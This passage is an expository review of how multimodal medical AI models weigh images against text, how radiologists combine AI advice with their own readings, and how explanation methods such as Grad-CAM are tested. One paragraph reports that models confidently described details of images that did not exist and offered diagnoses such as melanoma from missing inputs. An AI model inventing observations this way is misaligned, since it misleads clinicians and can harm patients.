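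MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank proposed in 2023, applies the idea to models of images and text. It estimates a Shapley value for each piece of text and each image patch by masking many combinations of them. It then adds up the absolute values for each kind of input, which discards the direction of each effect. The text's share is its total divided by the total for text and image together. The measure doesn't need correct answers, so it works equally well when the model is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model used an input well.

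*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a Swedish study of four cancers, uses a Shapley-based method to calculate each input's share of influence on the output of models that combine record data and text midway. Text had the largest share for colon and lung cancer, fixed patient data for breast cancer, and medication for prostate cancer. For lung cancer, however, a model with text alone did slightly better than the combined one, so an input can influence the output without improving the predictions.

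A different approach asks what the data contain, whatever the model does with them. Information theory can measure how much an image and a record together reduce uncertainty about a disease, and divide the total into four parts:

total = shared + unique to the image + unique to the record + joint

An X-ray and the report on it hold mostly shared information. A list of blood thinners is unique to the record. Joint information appears only when both inputs are present. For example, air under the diaphragm on a film is usually harmless just after abdominal surgery and often an emergency otherwise, so the film is hard to interpret without the date of the operation. Removal fails partly because taking out one input loses none of the shared information and all of the joint information. Researchers can measure only three quantities (the information in the image, in the record and in both), which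 is not enough to determine four unknowns (the shared part, the joint part and the part unique to each input). They also need a definition of "shared", and different definitions can give different results. These quantities are hard to estimate for data as complex as images, and the estimates are averages over many patients, so they may not hold for a particular one.

### Why training can favour one input

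Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. If a few entries in the record predict the disease fairly well, the early adjustments mostly strengthen the network's use of those entries. Once the errors are small, further adjustments do little to improve the image encoder. Researchers call this greedy learning, and the finished model may use much less of the image than it could have learned to use from the same data.

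One remedy is to leave out inputs at random during training, so that the model can't always rely on the easiest one. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout* (2025) describes a model trained this way. On one cancer dataset, it still performed barely better with images and tabular data than with tabular data alone. The researchers point out that the table included shape measurements, which were already highly predictive. Relying on one input isn't always a defect, since that input may hold most of the information.

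Another reason vision-language models favour text is that developers usually build them on existing language models. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage* that such a model can often work out the expected answer from the question, so training does little to make it use the picture. They present this as a hypothesis and did not examine the models' internal workings. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes countering this by training the model on similar-looking images with different labels, so that the question alone is no longer enough to answer correctly.

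A model can also rely on the wrong part of a single input. In shortcut learning, it uses a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Badgeley and colleagues found a clear case in 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Their image model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Other models used the same images to identify the scanner model almost perfectly and to predict, with an AUROC of 0.79, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Patients with a suspected fracture tend to go to particular departments, which use particular scanners, and those scanners leave traces in the image.

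The researchers then chose test patients without fractures who resembled the fracture patients in more and more respects, and tested the same image model again.

| Test patients matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables such as scanner and priority | 0.52 |

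In the last row the model does no better than chance, so it had been predicting fractures mostly from who the patients were and how the hospital handled them. A radiologist could easily have mistaken its output for an independent reading of the bone. If she then raised her estimate because the patient had fallen, she would have counted some of the evidence twice.

The experiment was small by later standards, with only 572 fractures among the training images, and shrinking the X-rays may have erased fine fracture lines. Models do not always rely on shortcuts. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an Australian model, matching fewer variables, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The model's developers had twice as many training images and a higher fracture rate, and they cropped each film to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution.

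### Answers without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six vision-language models use the images they receive, by giving them quiz questions from two medical journals with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA. Many of the questions evidently contain enough text to answer them. The team then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them, mostly because it declined to answer, which is the right response from a clinical tool, though the test counts it as failure.

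Asadi and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with the image and guesses without it keeps 71% of its accuracy. The team got a stronger result by training a small language model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a test set it had not seen, it beat the leading multimodal models and, by more than 10%, the average radiologist. Without images, it must have relied on patterns in the wording of the questions and answers.

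The same team asked models about images that did not exist. On average, the models described details of the missing image in more than 60% of cases, without expressing any doubt. When Gemini 3 Pro had to give a diagnosis from a missing heart tracing or skin photograph, its frequent answers included heart attack and melanoma. If an upload fails in a hospital, a doctor could therefore disagree with a finding that is not based on any image.

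Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that scans help on some questions and hurt on others. In *JMed48k* (2026), which tests models on Japanese licensing examinations, commercial models averaged 77.3% on questions with scans and 68.1% on the same questions with the scans removed. The 9.2-point difference is the share of questions they answered correctly only with the scan, minus the share they answered correctly only without it, so some scans may have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

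In *IMCBench* (2026), which simulates conversations with patients, removing the medical history lowered the models' safety rating by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, more than removing the image did. The simulated patients could still describe in everyday words what the image showed, so the comparison understates the image's value.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found a basic problem with removal tests. They replaced each chest X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three models that normally used the X-ray then answered a question about a finding, they answered "no", so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no".

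### Swapped images and contradictory text

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on swaps. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film shows fluid around the lung. For the questions about a finding, they kept the wording and replaced the film with another patient's. In the first test the new film had the same correct answer, and in the second it had the opposite one. They then counted how many of a model's originally correct answers changed. A model that read every film correctly would change none of its answers in the first test and all of them in the second.

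| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 69% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58% | 24% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 47% | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 48% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma use the film, but keep about half of their correct answers when the film no longer supports them. Mistral's answers change about equally often in both tests, so they don't depend on the finding. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to everything. A language model that received no films scored 55%, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med. It scored 92% on one group of questions, in which the finding was always present.

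A model that changes its answer to match a swapped film may still be relying on a shortcut, such as a tube that often accompanies the disease. To test this, the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. On 100 films, this changed 21% to 28% of the correct answers from Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma, compared with 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's. The marked areas often missed part of the evidence, so a low percentage does not prove that a model relied on the wrong part of the film.

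On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%. The models' stated confidence would not help a doctor sort good answers from bad, because it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the marked area. The tests covered only yes-or-no answers from models that anyone can download.

Gu and colleagues tested commercial models on 40 questions after replacing each picture with one that matched a previously wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the researchers call brittle. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers, nearly all of which were now wrong. A score of about half suggests that GPT-5 followed the new picture in many cases.

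When the text and the image conflict, multimodal models usually follow the text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether 1,000 chest X-rays were normal, and supplied a text with each film. They then swapped either the text or the film for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy in the table is the share of answers that matched the original patient's diagnosis.

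| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original film and text | 83% | 83% |
| Text alone | 83% | 83% |
| Film alone | 67% | 68% |
| Original film, opposite text | 18% | 17% |
| Opposite film, original text | 82% | 82% |

A model that looked only at the text would produce almost exactly these results. It would be right 83% of the time with the original text and wrong about as often with the opposite text. Both models did better than chance with the film alone, so they could extract some information from it, but they used almost none of it when text was available. Instructing them to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

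Some of the weight given to the text in this experiment may have been justified. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text as clinical history in some places and as the radiology report in others. If it was the report, it contained a radiologist's reading, which is often sensible to trust over one's own uncertain view of a film. Software also extracted the labels used as correct answers from the reports, which favours the text. But a model that follows the report when the film contradicts it cannot serve as a check on the report.

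The team also added up to five old reports to each case, mostly about other parts of the body, such as the knee or the wrist. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but the accuracy of MedGemma 1.5, a smaller medical model, fell from 85% to 71%. Newer versions of the commercial models may do better, but the medical versions of open models in this study did not reliably resist misleading text.

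Models also seldom point out that the inputs conflict. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), researchers paired clinical descriptions with mismatched images. Claude 3.5 flagged 35.0% of the mismatches, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. These models are now old, and the missing warnings may partly reflect a failure to report mismatches that the network had detected. *MedProb* (2026) supports that possibility. Researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, one of the models that followed the text in the study by Restrepo and colleagues. On one set of medical questions, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time with the correct image, 67.2% with a blank one and 66.5% with an image from a different question. The network therefore contained information from the image, whether or not its written answers used it.

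## How two opinions should be combined, and how radiologists combine them

A physician who knows that a tool's answer came mostly from the X-ray still has to decide how much it should change her mind. If she knows how reliable each opinion is and how much the two overlap, she can use probability theory to calculate this exactly. In a large experiment, radiologists departed from the calculated result in two ways, and on average they gained nothing from a tool that was more accurate than most of them.

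### Bayes' rule and double counting

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Under Bayes' rule, each new finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

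Suppose 10% of the patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The odds rise from 1/9 to 6/9, a probability of 40%. An AI tool then flags the same X-ray. It flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the flag were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 48/9, a probability of 84%.

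But the tool may have reacted to the shadow that she has already counted. The ratio she needs is the one among patients whose films show such a shadow. If the tool flags 90% of those who have pneumonia and 60% of those who don't, that ratio is only 1.5, and the odds rise to 9/9, or 50%. The full rule is:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for her reading × ratio for the tool's output among patients with the same reading

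The table shows the same figures for 1,000 imaginary patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. The last column is what a radiologist would conclude if she treated the two opinions as independent.

| Radiologist | Tool | With pneumonia | Without | Correct probability | If taken as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Flag | 54 | 54 | 50% | 84% |
| Shadow | No flag | 6 | 36 | 14% | 13% |
| No shadow | Flag | 26 | 36 | 42% | 28% |
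| No shadow | No flag | 14 | 774 | 2% | 1% |

Double counting causes the largest errors when the radiologist and the tool agree. In this example, if the radiologist saw a shadow, a flag from the tool should raise her estimate only from 40% to 50%, while no flag should lower it to 14%. If the film looked clear to her, a flag should raise her estimate from 5% to 42%, because the tool must have reacted to something she didn't see.

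A radiologist can calculate the ratio of 8 from the tool's sensitivity and specificity alone. To calculate the 1.5, she needs a set of films that both she and the tool have read. She usually won't have one, so she will have to guess.

### The experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how radiologists make this calculation. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals and the rest from the staff of VinMec, a Vietnamese health system. The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The AI tool was CheXpert, a network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each finding on a list.

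The design was two-by-two. Every radiologist saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether she also saw the tool's probabilities and whether she saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). For each finding, she set a slider to the probability that it was present, then said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

To see how one person changes her mind about one patient, researchers need her opinion of the same case with and without the tool, but she may remember the case. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by running three versions:

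- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists, all from VinMec, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the tool and then again with it.

Beforehand, participants saw 50 sample films with the tool's output, learned that the tool used only the X-ray, and had to pass a short quiz. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the tool was inaccurate.

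The reference standard came from a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a whitened area of lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest).

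### What the advice did

The tool's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the tool's probability with the radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates therefore added useful information, and combining them perfectly with the tool's would have been more accurate than using the tool alone.

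The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, so giving a 30% probability to an absent finding is an error of 0.30. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Adding the tool's probabilities increased it by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The radiologists did respond to the tool, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to its own, and they took about 4% longer per patient.

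The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the tool's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was middling. There were too few cases above 80% to say much about them, so the evidence that confident advice helps comes mainly from cases where the tool was confident that a finding was absent.

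Advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this pattern may be noise, because a radiologist who says 50% in a careless moment will tend to do better on a second reading with or without help, and one who says 5% by luck will tend to do worse. Sorting the cases by the tool's probability avoids this problem.

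### Two ways to misuse advice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' behaviour with a version of Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log(odds stated with the tool) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the tool's output) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

A radiologist gives weight *b* to the tool and weight *d* to her own reading. If she combines the two perfectly, *b* = *d* = 1 and she uses the ratio among patients with the same reading, which was 1.5 in the example. The researchers call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d* and automation bias when *b* is larger. They call it signal dependence neglect when she uses 8 instead of 1.5.

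Underweighting the tool cannot make its advice harmful as long as the radiologist weighs her own reading correctly and allows for the overlap between the two. Her estimate then always moves towards the correct one but stops short of it, so it crosses a treatment threshold only if the correct estimate would too. For the patient whose film looked clear to her but whom the tool flagged, her own estimate is 5% and the correct one is 42%. If she gives the tool half its proper weight, she ends at 16%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, she treats, as she should. With a threshold of 30%, she makes the same decision as she would have without the tool and misses a chance to improve it.

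Ignoring the overlap removes this protection, because her estimate can overshoot. The radiologist who saw the shadow started at 40% and should end at 50%. If she multiplies her odds by 8 instead, she ends at 84%. With a treatment threshold of 60%, she would then treat, although neither her own reading nor a correct combination would have led her to.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the tool's can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that a finding is present in 15% of patients and the tool gives this patient a 30% probability. Taken alone, that is evidence for the finding. But if she has seen a suspicious shadow, and the tool usually gives 70% to films with such a shadow when the finding is present, then 30% is evidence against it, and she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, when the tool gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists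 raised their own probabilities on average, although combining the two opinions correctly would have lowered them.

The researchers fitted three versions of the formula to cases that the same radiologist judged with and without the tool. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better than the two in which they account for it. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the tool about a quarter of its proper weight.

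In the imaginary pneumonia case, a radiologist with these weights who saw the shadow would put the probability of pneumonia at about 55% after the flag, close to the correct 50%, because her two mistakes nearly cancel. If her film had looked clear, she would put it at about 11%, when the correct answer is 42%. Underweighting does the most harm when the tool has picked up something she missed.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped all the readings by how ignoring the overlap should affect them, then checked how the advice had affected them.

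| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which is the average effect in the experiment.

The estimate of a quarter is less secure than it looks because it treats the radiologists' stated probabilities as accurate. A radiologist who says 90% may be right only 70% of the time. When the researchers first converted each radiologist's probabilities into the frequencies with which the findings were present, the weights were 0.60 for the tool and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. On that estimate, radiologists underreact to both sources almost equally, and automation neglect nearly vanishes. The model that ignores the overlap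 between the two sources still fitted best by a wide margin, so the evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect.

### Who gains from advice

Radiologists' behaviour varied widely, and 48% of them improved with the tool. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the public data on all 227 to look for what distinguishes those who improved. He included 15 findings and counted a radiologist as right about a finding when her probability and the panel's were both above or both below 50%. On this measure, average accuracy was 90.09% without the tool and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error in every 19. High accuracy is easy to reach this way because most findings are absent in most patients, and a radiologist who says so is counted as right.

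Radiologists gained more if they were initially less accurate. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a further gain of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The link with confidence is plausible, because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong has a better idea of when to defer. But both associations are small and lose statistical significance in some of Martin's alternative samples. Martin also co-authored the earlier study whose result he set out to extend.

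### The best division of cases

Since the radiologists combined the two opinions badly, Agarwal and colleagues asked when it would be better not to combine them. They used the tool's probability of airspace opacity to assign each patient to the tool alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the tool's output. They aimed to minimise the cost of errors plus $10 of a radiologist's time. They weighted the errors using the radiologists' own recommendations, in which the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss.

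If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the tool should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should read more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should not see the tool's output. Radiologists who combined their own opinion with the tool's perfectly would be much more useful. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the tool would then decide 21% of cases alone, and a radiologist would use the tool to decide the rest.

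The calculation covers one finding at a time, so it overstates how much time automation saves. A radiologist who must still search the film for a dozen other findings saves little time when the tool has assessed one. The researchers also warn that radiologists may read differently once they know why a case has come to them. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, has proposed a less strict arrangement, which the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises. The tool would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the others, seeing its output only when they were unsure.

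### How far the experiment can be trusted

The five specialists on the panel can agree and still be wrong, but Agarwal and colleagues had few alternatives. Most chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition. The claim that the tool outperforms most radiologists depends heavily on whose opinion is used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the two standards agreed on 89% of cases, but the tool's rank among the radiologists fell from the 78th percentile to the 43rd, or to the 48th if those participants had not seen the patient's history. The participants' standard isn't neutral either, because it counts any mistake they share as correct.

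The finding that the tool's advice does not help on average is more robust. Across the standards tried, error with the tool's output ranged from about 3% lower to about 9% higher than without it.

CheXpert is also an old tool. It dates from 2019 and at best matched commercial products when some of the participants used it. A better tool would deserve more weight, and underweighting it would do more harm. It would still use the same film as the radiologist, so their information would still overlap. The researchers leave open whether their results hold for generative AI, which gives reasons and prose rather than a number.

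Finally, the participants were reading past cases remotely, with no patient waiting. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they matched the accuracy of the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the films, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Inexperience with this tool is a more likely explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that radiologists in one hospital system rejected 30% of a tool's positive findings of blood clots in the lung at first and 12% by the second year, so the weight that clinicians give a tool can change a great deal with use. Agarwal and colleagues first issued their study in July 2023 as a working paper, which is not peer reviewed, and have revised it several times since.

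### Combined performance in other studies

Researchers who pool such experiments compare people with AI to people without it, and also to whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Synergy means that the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone.

The newest of these analyses, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI in all fields. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile of unaided ones. But they did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters test the AI by itself. Results varied very widely between experiments, and small studies tended to report larger gains, which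 may inflate the first figure. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked 30 papers at each stage.

The pattern matches a 2024 analysis by the same three researchers, which covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The corresponding figures were a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that, in the 2024 analysis, collaboration helped more when the person was initially better than the AI, and people often made the results worse when the AI was better. This is compatible with the 2026 analysis, in which people gained most from AI that was stronger than they were, because the two results use different baselines. A weak reader gains a lot from a strong tool, but the pair can still score lower than the tool would have alone.

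Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians working with language models did not consistently outperform the models alone, though they called the evidence preliminary. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination seldom outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and clinicians did better when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that researchers define effectiveness inconsistently, which limits such comparisons.

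One objection to these experiments is that they give people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 analysis, re-examined its 74 studies and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Studies that gave feedback showed somewhat more synergy, though the reply describes this result as tentative. The objection also applies to the chest X-ray experiment. Its participants saw samples of the tool's output, but Agarwal and colleagues describe no feedback on individual cases and leave training to later research. A radiologist can hardly learn that the tool's flag is worth 1.5 rather than 8 without finding out which flagged patients were ill.

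Another approach is to combine the opinions without relying on the clinician to do it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled diagnoses from several people and several language models. According to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*, it drew on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than people or models alone because people and models made different mistakes. This is consistent with the X-ray experiment, in which a statistical formula that used only the separate answers of the radiologists and the tool beat both the tool and most of the radiologists. However, the cases in the Max Planck study were written descriptions, so every person and model worked from the same text, and nobody had to examine a patient.

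## What explanation methods show about a recommendation

A radiologist could allow for the overlap between her own reading and the tool's if she knew what the tool's output was based on. Developers offer explanations for this purpose, from coloured maps to paragraphs of prose. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to a clinician. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The hip fracture model that Badgeley and colleagues studied relied mostly on who the patients were and how the hospital handled them. A map highlighting the bone would have looked sensible to a radiologist but misled her about what the model relied on.

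### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that raised the tool's score for a finding. A common method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM then takes these steps:

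1. Take the network's score for one finding, such as pneumonia.
2. For every square of every feature map, calculate how much the score would rise if the number there rose slightly (the gradient).
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps up, square by square.
5. Set negative totals to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it on top in colour.

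Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. A square with values of 4 and 2 gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and appears warm. A square with values of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which the method sets to 0. The second square is evidence against pneumonia, but on the screen it looks the same as a square that made no difference, so a radiologist who believes the film is normal can't see which parts of it counted against pneumonia.

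The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 squares. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each square would cover about 2.5 cm, more than the width of many lung nodules. Enlarging the grid makes it look smoother without adding detail. A warm patch shows only a location, so the tool may have reacted to a shadow in the lung, the rib in front of it or a tube that crosses it.

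### Scores for each entry in the record

For tools that work from the patient's record, the usual explanation is a ranked list of entries from the record, each with a number for how far it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The clinician might see that a high lactate added nine percentage points and a fast heart rate added six. SHAP, a popular method, estimates these numbers as Shapley values. LIME changes the patient's values many times, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

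Clinicians can easily misread these numbers, which describe the model, as facts about the patient. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may take such associations for causes. If a low blood protein level raised the score, correcting it won't necessarily help the patient. But the list of reasons can expose a model's weakness. If Epic's first sepsis model had listed an antibiotic order among its reasons, the doctor who placed the order would have known that the alert was partly based on her own suspicion.

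### Similar cases, altered images and named concepts

Some tools compare the lists of numbers that the network computes for each patient and retrieve the past patients whose numbers are closest to the new patient's. The clinician might see five old films with their confirmed diagnoses. She can judge whether they resemble the new film, but she cannot see why the network treated them as similar. It might have matched them only because they all came from the same scanner.

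Other methods alter the image until the system's answer changes. A second network, trained to generate images, might fill in a shadow or shrink an enlarged heart, and the clinician compares the two versions. This can show what kind of change matters, which a heat map can't. But the second network may change several things at once or draw something that no patient would have. Each altered image also shows only one of the many changes that would lead to a different answer.

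Users can also ask a language model what would change its answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, found that the models' replies did not reliably identify the facts that determined their decisions. A system that applied formal rules did better because its stated reasons were the rules it used. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds that citing the facts behind a diagnosis and naming a realistic change that would justify a different one are separate abilities, so a model may have only one of them.

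A concept-based model first scores features that doctors have names for, such as an irregular margin on a breast lump, and then calculates its answer from those scores. If a radiologist thinks the margin is smooth, she can correct that score and see whether the answer changes. This lets her locate a disagreement more precisely than the other explanation methods described here. The model can use only the concepts on its list unless the developers let other information affect the answer, in which case the concept scores no longer fully explain it.

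### Confidence figures and written reasons

A confidence figure is the tool's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. If the tool is well calibrated, 70 out of every 100 patients given a 70% probability of a disease have it. The figure doesn't include reasons for the answer, and it can be right on average but wrong for a particular group. For example, if 68 of the 90 patients without kidney failure have the disease but only 2 of the 10 on dialysis do, the overall rate is still 70%.

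In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the clinician reads something that resembles a colleague's note. The way the model generates text does not ensure that this reasoning describes the calculation behind the answer, so researchers have to test whether it does.

### What an input list would have told the nurse

Adam Hart refused to give fluids after he saw a dialysis catheter. The published accounts don't include the list of inputs his hospital's tool used, so we can only guess what an explanation would have shown him. If it had listed low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and the patient's age, Hart would have learned that the alert was based on things he already knew. If the tool had no information about the catheter, the explanation could not have mentioned it, and Hart would have had to notice the omission himself.

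He could notice it only if the list was complete. Many displays show just the few largest contributions. If dialysis is missing from the top five, the tool may never have received it, or may have received it and given it little weight. If the tool never received it, Hart has new evidence and should rely less on the alert. If the tool gave it little weight, he needs to ask whether that was sensible. A plain list of every value the tool received for this patient would show which happened. The software can print that list exactly, but it can only estimate the size of each contribution.

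Suppose the list had included a high level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. Sepsis can damage the kidneys, so a tool may treat high creatinine as a sign of sepsis. But creatinine is usually high in dialysis patients anyway, so an attribution that ranked it near the top would have given Hart a reason to doubt the diagnosis as well as the treatment.

He objected to the fluids, and an explanation of the sepsis score doesn't cover the protocol that called for them. To settle the disagreement, Hart and the charge nurse needed to know the protocol's reason for giving fluids and whether it made an exception for kidney failure.

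### Testing heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of heat maps, also called saliency maps, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes cannot be showing what the trained network learned. Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM draw much finer and more attractive maps, but they failed because their maps did not depend on the weights, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

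One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the images and the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from its own network design changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

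Early results on medical images were poor. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods on two datasets. Five failed the randomisation test on one dataset and two on the other, and all eight failed at least one of the study's criteria. They also located abnormalities less accurately than networks trained to do so. The paper recommended using such a network if the clinician wants to know where the abnormality is.

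Another test is to delete the highlighted region and see whether the score falls more than it does when a random region of the same size is removed. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a map made by covering one patch of the image at a time, and found the two maps very similar in their example. But in any removal test, part of the fall in score may be the network's reaction to an unfamiliar black square. Retraining the network on films with regions removed avoids this, but the network being tested is then a different one.

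Researchers can also compare a heat map with an outline drawn by an expert. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study of seven methods and ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose on chest X-rays. All seven methods located the findings less accurately than a radiologist did. A doctor would want to know if the model used the wrong part of the film, but a mismatch with the outline doesn't establish this, because the map may instead misrepresent the model.

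The same problem affects *PulmoX-Net* (2026), in which clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray model. They found that 95 at least partly matched the expected abnormality and that 9 visibly highlighted artefacts. These judgements measure how plausible the maps look to clinicians. The review also included only films that the model had classified correctly, but a clinician who disagrees with a tool most needs the map when the tool is wrong.

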